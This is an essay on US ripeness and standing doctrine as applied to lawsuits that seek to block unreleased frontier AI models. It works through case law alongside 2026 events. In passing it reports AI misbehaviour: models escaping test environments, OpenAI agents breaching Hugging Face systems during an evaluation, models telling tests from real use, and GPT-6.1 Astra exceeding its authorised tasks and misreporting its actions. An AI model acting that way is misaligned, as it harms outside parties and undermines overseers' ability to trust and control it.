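# Ripeness and the Timing of Lawsuits Against Unreleased Frontier AI Models

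## What a challenge before release is, and which rules govern its timing

A pre-release challenge is a lawsuit that asks a court to stop, delay or put conditions on an AI model before the developer makes it available to anyone outside the company. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, before anyone argues about whether the model is dangerous, the developer can argue that courts decide only existing disputes and that this one does not exist yet.

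Courts now have such cases before them. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, nonprofits sued those five developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Florida had asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending when the nonprofits filed.

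### What an outsider can know at each stage

How early someone can sue depends partly on what she can find out, which changes as a model develops from a plan into a product. The stages of development overlap in practice.

While a developer is planning a model, outsiders know little beyond its ambitions and spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites this goal as a sign of where companies are heading, but it is not tied to a particular model. Companies also have reason to keep the start of a training run quiet, because early word of it is business information that competitors could use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

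The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides training into two parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds text, images and audio through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably during training. Someone who sued at this stage would have to describe the model before even its developer could do so fully.

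Developers alternate post-training with tests, and some of the testers work for the government. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Federal officials may therefore know much that the public does not. Even the terms of the testing are unclear. The White House finalized a voluntary framework in August, but it was unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, and still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Even if a plaintiff obtained the test results, they would not reliably predict how the model behaves in use, and models have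 become more likely to distinguish testing from use.

A company may use a model internally well before releasing it, or may never release it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before their public release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small, but it suggests that release may be a less dependable milestone than it sounds.

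Outsiders also have the least information about internal use. A product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and independent analysis. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model generates none of these, though it may run with fewer safeguards than the public version. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential.

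An outsider is most likely to learn something specific about a model when its developer assesses it for dangerous capabilities. The best example is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, which announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's own risk rules, a model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI described the new security controls and said it was pausing internal work that did not meet them. It gave no release date, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the timing as unclear.

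OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical finding. It reported some results, including that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation, and said that OpenAI planned to make the model available "soon". More detail would come at launch in the system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a model. A plaintiff trying to prevent the launch would therefore have received the full evidence only on launch day.

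Release takes two forms. With a hosted service, people use the model through a website or a programming interface, while its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on machines the developer controls. Outsiders can now probe the model, and the developer can still change it or shut it off. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy and run, and cannot recall them. Researchers can then study the model more closely than at any earlier stage, but the developer is least able to act on what they find.

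### A resident sues a month before release

Suppose a developer announces a new model for the first of next month and admits it cannot rule out that the model could break into well-defended computer systems. A resident of Fresno, California, fears that someone will use it to shut down her city's water utility. She sues now, asking a federal court to stop the release.

The developer's lawyers will start with justiciability, the question of whether a court may decide this kind of dispute at all. In federal court, the rules come from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to actual cases and controversies. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, observes that the Supreme Court created the detailed rules, which neither the Constitution's text nor its framers expressly mentioned.

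Standing concerns the plaintiff, who must show a concrete injury of her own, actual or imminent, that the developer caused and the court can remedy. The resident has trouble on several of these points because everyone in Fresno shares her fear, and the harm would come through a stranger who may not yet have decided to attack.

Ripeness is the rule about timing, which FindLaw's *The Ripeness Doctrine* describes as preventing courts from getting involved in disputes too soon. Under the Supreme Court's usual formula, a claim is unripe if it rests on "contingent future events" that may turn out differently or never happen. The resident's claim depends on the developer going ahead with the release, its safeguards failing, an attacker choosing her utility, and the attack working. This chain of events also weakens her argument for standing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has remarked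 that the two rules often intersect because both depend on whether the plaintiff has suffered adequate harm.

Mootness can end a case that the court could properly hear when it was filed. If the developer cancels the launch two weeks after the resident files, the court may have nothing left to stop. If the developer launches early, the court can no longer prevent the launch, although the resident might still ask for another remedy, such as an order to withdraw a hosted service.

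She wants an injunction, a court order that makes a party do something or refrain from it. Because she has only a month, she would ask for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the developer until the court decides the case, or a temporary restraining order, which is its short emergency form. She would have to meet a separate test for this relief, and plaintiffs with serious claims can still fail it. In March 2025, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, denied Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor, a preliminary injunction to block the company's conversion into a for-profit. Lovely explains in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that both the facts and the law must clearly favor the plaintiff. The judge doubted Musk's standing on most of his claims and called the central question in his best claim a "toss-up", but offered him an early trial.

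### Three kinds of suit

The resident sued the developer in federal court. Different timing rules would have applied if she had sued a government body or sued the developer in state court.

A suit against a government body challenges a decision, such as a regulation or a permit, and the classic ripeness cases are of this kind. One is *Texas v. United States* (1998), in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court. Texas had passed a law that let the state appoint a master or a management team to oversee a failing school district, and it wanted a court to declare in advance that such appointments did not need federal clearance under the Voting Rights Act. The Court refused to decide. Texas could not name a district where an appointment was likely, state policy required officials to try milder sanctions first, and the state hoped never to need the power. Scalia considered whether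 the issue was fit for a decision and what hardship delay would cause, and found against Texas on both. He contrasted *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), in which companies had to change their product labels under threat of criminal punishment.

These precedents fit the resident poorly. Texas and the companies in *Abbott* challenged rules that applied to them, so a court could measure hardship by what the rules made them do. The resident does not have to do anything while she waits, so her only hardship is worry. She may also have no federal decision to challenge. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance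 requirement. Conner still calls the resulting arrangement "de facto" licensing, but a court might not find a reviewable decision in it.

A federal suit against a private developer involves no government decision, but Article III still limits when it can be brought. In a census case excerpted in Oregon State University's teaching materials, the Supreme Court traced both standing and ripeness to Article III's requirement of a case or controversy, which applies whoever the defendant is. A developer would probably argue first that the plaintiff lacks standing because the injury is not imminent, and then make much the same argument about ripeness. Musk's suit was also a federal suit against a private developer, though it concerned OpenAI's corporate form rather than a particular model.

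State courts generally follow similar rules, but Article III does not bind them in the same way. Some states, for example, allow advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question without a live dispute, according to FindLaw's *Justiciability Doctrines*. The nonprofits also based their claims on state law, relying on California's law against unfair business practices and accusing the developers of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. Hindustan Times reports that their complaint cites both future harm and incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. Including those incidents is sensible because they have already happened and so are not speculative.

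### The bind, and whether it is a defect

Before release, the developer's lawyers can argue that the harm is speculative because the model may change, the launch may slip, or the safeguards may hold, and within a month after release they can argue that the court has nothing left to prevent. Both arguments may be honest and correct. The strongest form of the objection to these timing rules is that they leave no day on which a court would hear a suit to prevent the harm. The evidence that would make the harm look imminent arrives with the release or after it, and the developer controls both that evidence and the release date. If the developer publishes the weights, no court order can bring them back, and if it only ever uses the model internally, there is no release for the plaintiff to wait for.

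Policymakers face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench bad rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A legislature may act on a mere possibility of harm, which a federal court generally may not do. In May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff paper *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* described frontier risks as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but potentially catastrophic or even existential. A federal judge who agreed that the risks were speculative and remote would have to dismiss the case without considering how severe the harm could be.

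In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early findings on Astra as evidence of growing risk. But an attack during one evaluation does not show that a different, unreleased model will injure a particular plaintiff.

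Defenders of the present rules would reply that the bind is not a defect, because courts should not rule on events that may never happen. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and had sometimes misreported its actions. A judge who spent September on a motion to block that launch would have wasted the month. The first Astra also supports the reply. OpenAI spent the weeks before its September announcement strengthening and testing the model's protections, so a ruling in early August would have rested on safeguards that were soon out of date. Scalia had this sort of error in mind when he declined to trust the Court's "powers of imagination" about how the Texas law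 might operate.

This seems right for most suits. It is less convincing where the release cannot be undone, because the Court in *Texas* thought waiting would do the state very little harm. Scalia wrote that if Texas was confident of its position, it could appoint a master and defend the appointment if somebody sued. The resident has no comparable option. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI cancelled the launch based on tests it ran and judged itself. If it had judged them differently, outsiders might have learned of the results only at launch.

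A fact that already exists on the day the resident files would help her most. It might be a government approval, the developer's breach of a legal duty, the developer's own finding of danger, or damage done during testing. Any of these would be a pre-release trigger, an event before release that could make the claim fit for a court to decide, and would leave the judge with less to predict.

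## How courts decide whether a claim is ripe

The modern test for ripeness comes from a dispute about drug labels. In 1962 Congress required the makers of prescription drugs to print each drug's "established name" on its label, in type at least half as large as the brand name. It wanted doctors and patients to notice that many familiar brands were identical to much cheaper drugs sold under less familiar names. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then issued a stricter rule requiring the established name to appear every time the brand name did. Before he enforced it against anyone, 37 manufacturers and their trade association sued, arguing that Congress had never given him that power.

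In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the government argued that drug manufacturers had sued too soon. The court of appeals agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained that ripeness keeps courts out of abstract disagreements about policy and protects an agency from interference until it has made a formal decision and somebody has felt the effects. A judge should therefore consider whether the court can properly decide the issue now (fitness) and what the parties would suffer if the court waited (hardship).

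Fitness was the easier part because both sides treated the case as a question about what Congress had meant, so a judge would learn little by waiting to see the rule in operation. The rule was also the agency's settled position, not a draft or the view of a junior official.

On hardship, complying with the rule would have required the companies to change all their labels and advertisements, destroy their printed stock and invest in new type and supplies. If they carried on as before, they risked criminal and civil penalties for selling "misbranded" drugs, in a business that depends on public confidence. The government argued that the harm was only financial and that the Justice Department would seek only civil remedies. Harlan rejected both arguments because the rule applied directly to the companies and required them to change their everyday business at once, and because a promise the government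 made after they sued could not defeat a properly brought suit.

The government also feared that early suits would delay the enforcement of drug law. Harlan thought this suit would speed enforcement, because a government win would bind most of the industry and a loss would let the agency revise its rule sooner. Filing a suit does not suspend the rule, and he thought a court would surely refuse to suspend it if the government could show that delay would endanger public health.

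On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967), the Court held that a challenge by the cosmetics industry was unripe. The rule at issue let the Commissioner stop certifying a company's color additives if the company refused to let inspectors see its factories, processes and formulas. The industry argued that Congress had always denied the agency this power over cosmetics. Harlan granted that the question was a legal one and that the rule was final, but wrote that the Court had "no idea whether or when" an inspection would happen, or what reasons the Commissioner would give for it. Those reasons mattered because the rule's validity depended partly on what enforcement problems the agency had met and how it would protect trade secrets.

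The cosmetics companies also did not have to do anything while they waited. A company that turned an inspector away would at most lose its certification temporarily, and it could promptly challenge that loss before the agency and then in court. Harlan concluded that "no irremediable adverse consequences" would follow from making the companies wait. His reasoning depends on a later suit working about as well as an earlier one.

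The same industry did better against a separate group of color-additive rules. In *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association*, also decided that day, the U.S. Supreme Court found the challenge ripe because it raised a straightforward question about which ingredients the law covered and the rules affected the companies immediately and severely. So besides being regulated businesses with a legal question, the plaintiffs had to show that the rule was already changing what they did.

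### Certain events, possible events and mere uncertainty

A future event can be certain enough to sue over. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a law that would transfer the property of bankrupt northeastern railroads, including Penn Central, to a new company called Conrail. Creditors objected that they would receive too little for it. Officials had not yet settled the final plan, but once it took effect, the law required a special court to order the transfer. Justice William Brennan reasoned that when a statute will inevitably operate against someone, the delay before it does so does not make the claim unripe. The Court therefore decided the creditors' claim, but ruled against them because they could later claim any shortfall from the government.

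In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Court found a challenge to one provision of California's nuclear law ripe and a challenge to another unripe. The first provision barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose permanently of high-level waste. Utilities could challenge this moratorium immediately because its validity was mainly a legal question and because, without an answer, a utility might spend years and millions of dollars planning a plant it could never open. The second provision required the commission to decide, plant by plant, whether there would be enough room to store spent fuel before permanent disposal. The Court refused to rule on that provision because the commission might find the storage adequate every time.

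An AI law could fall on either side of this line. A statute that banned training runs above a certain size would resemble the moratorium, since a developer would have to decide now whether to order chips and build data centers. A statute that let an agency review each new model would look more like the storage provision, at least until the agency rejected one. The school-district law in *Texas v. United States* (1998) was of the second kind, because Texas did not know whether it would ever use the law.

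In *Ohio Forestry v. Sierra Club* (1998), the government had made one decision but had several more to make. The Forest Service had adopted a plan for Ohio's Wayne National Forest that set logging goals and identified land suitable for timber. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, claimed that the plan allowed too much logging and clearcutting. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a unanimous Court, found the claim unripe because the plan did not authorize anyone to cut down trees. Before allowing any logging, the Forest Service had to choose a site, study the environmental effects, give the public notice and hear objections. The Sierra Club could sue when the Forest Service approved logging at a particular site.

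Breyer also made a point that may help plaintiffs in AI cases more than the holding hurts them. He distinguished the Sierra Club's claim from a claim that an agency had skipped a required environmental procedure. Someone injured by such a failure can sue as soon as it happens, because the claim will never get any riper. The same logic would presumably apply if a developer skipped a step that a statute required before training or release, provided that the statute let the plaintiff sue and the failure injured her.

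In *National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003), the Court narrowed what counts as hardship. The National Park Service had issued a regulation declaring that a federal statute on contract disputes did not cover the businesses that run hotels and shops in national parks. The businesses wanted a court to decide whether the regulation was right, because the answer affected how much they should bid for a contract. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, held that they had to wait for a real dispute because the regulation did not change how they ran their businesses, and mere uncertainty about a legal rule is not hardship. If it were, he reasoned, courts would be overwhelmed with requests for advice, since a business can price almost any deal more accurately if it knows the law.

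Finally, *Trump v. New York* (2020) shows that even a declared intention can be too uncertain for a claim to be ripe. President Trump had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to help him exclude immigrants without lawful status, to the extent feasible, from the population count used to divide seats in the House of Representatives. States sued. The Court found neither standing nor ripeness, because nobody knew how many people the government could identify and exclude, or whether any state would lose a seat or federal money. Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented, arguing that a government openly pursuing an allegedly unlawful goal should not escape review by suggesting that it might not fully succeed. President Biden revoked the order the next month, and the exclusion never took place.

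Breyer's argument would probably do little to help someone suing an AI company over its announced plans, even before a sympathetic judge. The order described exactly what the government meant to do and to whom, whereas a developer's announcement that it intends to build an automated researcher by 2028 leaves almost everything uncertain, including whether the system would injure the plaintiff.

### Whether a court may decline a case it has the power to hear

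Courts have traditionally based ripeness on Article III and on prudence, meaning a court's own judgment that it should wait even though it could hear the case. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) cast doubt on the prudential basis. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticize candidates for Congress and feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. A unanimous Court let the group sue. It said that dismissing a case on prudential grounds is in tension with a federal court's duty to decide the cases within its power. It left the question open because the group easily met the fitness and hardship test.

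Ending prudential ripeness could help or hurt a plaintiff suing over an unreleased model. Once she had shown an imminent injury, she would no longer risk dismissal because a cautious judge found the subject too technical or too unsettled. But she may lose the hardship inquiry, where the argument about irreversible harm fits most naturally. Under a pure Article III approach, the hardship of waiting would not by itself make an uncertain injury imminent, so a plaintiff facing a moderately likely but permanent injury would be worse off than she would appear to be under *Abbott*.

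More recently, in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to the harm that waiting can cause, though the case concerned elections and standing, and the decision did not rest on ripeness. A congressman challenged an Illinois law under which officials count mail-in ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day. The court of appeals had called one of his alleged injuries, an inaccurate count, speculative because the election was months away and voting had not begun. A developer's lawyers would make a very similar argument about a model that has not launched.

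Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, let the congressman sue. He worried that if a candidate had to show a risk of losing, many disputes would reach the courts just before election day or after it. The Court has repeatedly told lower federal courts not to change election rules at the last minute, and ruling after the election is worse because the public may not accept a result that depends on which ballots a judge throws out. Roberts also doubted that judges could predict elections and did not want them to become "political prognosticators."

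The Fresno resident who fears an attack on her water utility could cite all this with some force. She also has no good time to sue, and a judge may be no more confident forecasting what a new model will do than forecasting an election. But Roberts's solution is hard for her to use. He let the congressman sue because he found that a candidate has a personal interest in lawful counting rules whether or not they cost him votes, not because he accepted a less likely injury. He also found that voters do not share this interest in the same way, and the resident's interest in a safe water supply looks more like the voters'.

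Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, rejected the argument from timing. She wrote that Article III's requirements do not ordinarily give way to a court's view of when hearing a case would be convenient. She also thought the problem was exaggerated, because a candidate only had to show a substantial risk of harm and could use polls, past results and experts as evidence. If she is right, plaintiffs suing over an unreleased AI model might be able to use similar evidence. But an election has a fixed date, a familiar procedure and decades of comparable data, and the release of a frontier model has none of these.

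### An untrained, a trained and a scheduled model

Courts developed the fitness and hardship factors in suits against the government. A judge hearing the resident's suit against a private developer might just decide whether her injury is imminent, without considering the two factors separately. Mostly the same facts matter either way, and they change a good deal as the model moves toward release.

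If the developer has announced a model but not trained it, the claim is almost certainly unfit, because even the developer cannot yet describe what the model will be able to do, what safeguards it will have or who will get to use it. Waiting also causes the resident little hardship, since the resident can still sue next month or next year, when everyone will know more. The exception is a claim that does not depend on the model's abilities. If a statute forbade training above a certain scale without a permit, and a developer began without one, a judge would not need to predict anything about the model to decide whether the developer had broken the law. The court would still have to decide whether the resident was the right person to bring the case.

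Once a developer has trained a model, some of the facts a court needs are available. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August 2026, after it warned about the model's cyber capability. A court could hear evidence about what the model did in tests, but it could not know which safeguards OpenAI would use at launch or whether the company would offer the full model outside a small group. A developer would compare this to the forest plan in *Ohio Forestry*, where the Forest Service had made a broad choice but still had several decisions to make before the plan affected anyone.

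The resident's case differs from the Sierra Club's on the point that mattered most to Breyer, which was whether the plaintiff could sue later. The Forest Service had to tell the public about a proposed cut and hear objections before it approved one, so the Sierra Club could count on a later chance to sue and lost little by waiting. A developer does not generally have to warn the public before it releases a model, and it can announce the release and make the model available on the same morning. The lack of required notice is probably the resident's best argument on hardship at any stage, but it does little to show fitness, and courts usually want both.

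A scheduled release is the easiest case, though still not easy. The developer has chosen a date and perhaps described the safeguards, so the court has a particular product to consider. But a statute made the railroad transfer inevitable, whereas a developer can change its mind about a launch up to the last minute, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if the launch is certain, the attack on Fresno's water is not. *Regional Rail* helps only a plaintiff whose injury follows from the inevitable event itself. The creditors in that case would lose their property through the transfer, while the attack on Fresno's water would require a third party to commit a crime after the launch.

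For this reason, a lawyer would try to describe the release itself as the wrong. She might argue, for instance, that the developer is about to launch the model without a legally required test. That gives the court a narrower question it can answer before the launch, though the client would still need to show an injury of her own.

How the developer plans to release the model also affects how much hardship waiting would cause. If the developer will run the model on its own machines, it can argue that the resident loses little by waiting, because a court could order it to withdraw the model later. Harlan took roughly this view of the cosmetics companies. If the developer will publish the weights, the argument fails, since a later order cannot recover the copies. Nothing in *Toilet Goods* suggests that Harlan would have made the companies wait if waiting had meant permanently losing their remedy.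 But he was considering a claim by companies that the rule plainly covered, and he did not have to decide how likely an irreversible harm must be before a court should step in.

### Why a developer can sue early

The position changes when a developer sues over a law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system publicly available to Californians. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The next day it posted a brief disclosure, which it said revealed no trade secrets, and it argued that the law would force it to reveal more.

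At that point nobody had enforced the law. In January, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general had not even issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be. The statute had no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing.

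California argued that xAI lacked standing, but Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed on 4 March 2026. PPC Land reports that he found a credible risk to the company because it had disclosed a little and clearly wanted to disclose no more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement. xAI could publish what it considered valuable secrets or wait to see whether the state enforced the law against it, a milder version of the choice that the drug companies faced in *Abbott*. In a filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI also claimed substantial ordinary compliance costs that it had "no hope of recovering" from the state.

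xAI sued even earlier in Colorado, where the law would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company asked a federal court to block the law before its planned effective date of 30 June 2026. Each violation would carry a $20,000 penalty, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. He had called it "really problematic," which might suggest that he was in no hurry to enforce it.

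In its Colorado complaint, xAI claimed that the law would in effect make it redesign its systems, including their training data and the standing instructions that shape their answers. If that is right, a law about models, in Colorado or elsewhere, can burden a developer before the affected model exists, because the developer has to choose the data before training. The utilities in *Pacific Gas* made much the same argument about plants they had not built. A resident who fears the same future model has no comparable expense, so a court would find her claim unripe until the model exists.

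Although xAI got an early hearing, Judge Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI had not shown that its own datasets were unusual enough to count as trade secrets. It also argued that the law was unclear about systems that incorporate other companies' technology, but the judge found this challenge too abstract for now because xAI had not alleged that it ran any. Its free-speech claim had only a "distinct possibility" of success. The concern behind ripeness, that a court will have to rule on facts nobody has supplied, therefore arose again at this stage and counted against xAI.

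xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed skeptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November 2026. Ten days later the court still had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The people AB 2013 is meant to help have a much smaller part in the case. An illustrator who suspects that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on her drawings might learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, as Popular AI explains. But she is not a party to the case, and neither are the scholars and civil society groups who joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of California. As amici, or friends of the court, they may offer arguments but do not control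 the case. If California had never passed the law, neither she nor they could have sued in federal court to demand one.

### Whether the difference is fair

The usual justification is that a company can use its own invoices and plans to prove that a law regulating it changes what it must do. Someone who complains that the government has failed to regulate another party has to show what that party will do next and how it will affect her. In her *Bost* dissent, Jackson quotes earlier decisions for the point that a person whom the government directly regulates ordinarily has little trouble showing injury, while standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who challenges the regulation, or lack of regulation, of somebody else.

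Early suits are also fairer to would-be defendants. Without them, a company that believed a law was invalid would have to break it and hope that a court agreed. Many would comply with invalid laws rather than risk a penalty. The resident never faces that choice. When a company challenges a law, the government represents the public by defending it, and *Abbott* lets the court keep the law in force in the meantime, as happened in California.

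Regulated companies' claims are not always ripe, either. The cosmetics makers in 1967 and the park businesses in 2003 both challenged rules about their own industries, but they lost because the rules did not immediately change how they had to behave. A developer that challenged a law allowing an agency to inspect its laboratories might lose for the same reason.

The justification is sound on evidence but weaker on hardship. Harlan let the drug companies sue over the threat of penalties and over printing costs, though they could have recovered from the printing costs. He thought the cosmetics companies could wait because a later suit would protect them. By that standard, a person facing harm that no later suit could repair has a stronger case for being heard early than a company facing an expense. Yet courts have mostly measured hardship by what a rule makes the plaintiff do, so they give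 little weight to what the resident could suffer by waiting. She may have a weak case on the likelihood of harm, but waiting could still hurt her.

The argument that the government represents the public also works only when the government is defending a law it has passed. When no law exists, or officials choose not to enforce one, nobody in court speaks for the people at risk. Judges then hear complaints about too much regulation well before they can hear complaints about too little. Two dissenters in *Abbott* anticipated something like this. Justice Abe Fortas warned that injunctions would now threaten programs important to public welfare. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the companies seeking early relief had used brand names to charge sick people exorbitant prices, the practice Congress had tried to check.

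Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, could undermine other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Even the intermediate free-speech test that Judge Bernal applied could give companies firmer grounds to sue and delay new laws. The concern is reasonable, but xAI's record so far does not support it. The company has delayed nothing in California, where the law it challenged has stayed in force and benefited the public.

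The other side can narrow the gap a little by choosing a plaintiff who has already spent money. Concurring in *Bost*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett recalled *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which farmers of conventional alfalfa challenged a decision to let others plant a genetically modified variety. The decision did not regulate these farmers, but they could sue because they had shown a reasonable probability that the modified gene would contaminate their crops and had paid for measures to prevent it. In Fresno, the water utility would therefore be a better plaintiff than the resident, because it might have bought new security equipment in response to the developer's announcement and could produce the receipts. The developer would reply, quoting Roberts, that nobody can "manufacture standing" by choosing to spend money, and that the expense counts only if it responds to a substantial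 risk of harm.

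## How likely and how near the harm must be

The rule against manufacturing standing comes from Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). In that case the U.S. Supreme Court took its strictest view of how likely a future injury must be. In 2008 Congress had made it easier for the government to collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. Officials no longer had to show probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent, though a special court still had to approve their procedures. American lawyers and human rights and media organizations sued the day the bill became law. They regularly spoke with people the government was likely to be watching and feared it would collect their side of the conversations too.

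The appeals court let the plaintiffs sue because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' injury depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use the 2008 law to do so when it had other methods available, get the special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

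Alito objected to both the number of steps and who controlled them. He wrote that the Court was reluctant to accept theories that require "guesswork as to how independent decisionmakers will exercise their judgment." The decision-makers in *Clapper* were at least identifiable officials and judges, whereas the Fresno resident has to predict the choices of an unidentified criminal.

Her lack of information would also count against her. The *Clapper* plaintiffs did not know whom the government was targeting, because it kept that secret. Alito answered that they had to prove their standing, and that the government did not have to disprove it by revealing its priorities. A developer that has kept its test results secret could make the same argument.

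The plaintiffs had also paid for precautions to keep their conversations confidential. Alito attributed these costs to their own fear. That reasoning matters for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), which has sued OpenAI under California law over the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the group claims a right to sue because it spent staff time and resources dealing with it. Its claim is stronger than the *Clapper* plaintiffs' in one respect, because the event it responded to had already happened. But nobody hacked LASST, so in a federal court OpenAI could still argue that the group chose to spend those resources.

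*Clapper* also answers the complaint that the timing rules leave no day on which anyone can sue. The plaintiffs argued that if they could not challenge the 2008 law, nobody could. Alito replied, quoting an earlier case, that this "is not a reason to find standing." He added that it was untrue, because other people could still challenge the law. The resident could fairly say that her situation is worse, but under the Court's rule that would not help her.

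### Certainly impending or a substantial risk

Taken literally, "certainly impending" would rule out almost every suit to prevent harm. SCOTUSblog noted that the *Clapper* majority took its rule from a 1923 natural gas case, and that the dissenters said the Court had never before used the rule to block a suit. In that 1923 case, *Pennsylvania v. West Virginia*, the Court let two states sue within days of a West Virginia law that threatened their gas supply, saying that a certainly impending injury "is enough". As Justice Breyer pointed out in his *Clapper* dissent, that wording makes such an injury sufficient without requiring it in every case.

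Breyer would have required a reasonable or high probability of harm, and he thought the plaintiffs had shown it. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of one of the lawyers. He argued that a judge only had to assume the government was doing its job to expect further interceptions.

Alito left some room for this view in a footnote. He acknowledged that the Court had sometimes allowed suits over a "substantial risk" of harm, but said the plaintiffs would fail that standard too, if it was any different. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List*, the Court listed the two standards as alternatives. It has never assigned a probability to either one or explained how much they differ.

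The lower standard has helped plaintiffs whose injury depended on other people breaking the law. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states objected to a citizenship question on the census because they expected some immigrant households not to respond, which would cost the states federal money. The government replied that those households would be violating the law that requires people to answer the census. All nine justices found standing because the evidence showed that people would probably react in this predictable way. The resident could use this case to argue that a criminal's free choice does not automatically break the chain of causation. However, predicting that some households out of millions will skip a form is much easier than predicting that somebody will attack one water utility.

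Judges have used both standards in suits against OpenAI. In 2024 the news site Raw Story and another outlet alleged that the company had stripped copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. They sought an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024), arguing that the current version of ChatGPT was likely to reproduce their work because earlier versions had produced a good deal of plagiarized text. Judge Colleen McMahon found no "substantial risk" of this because OpenAI had trained on so much material that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any particular article, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024).

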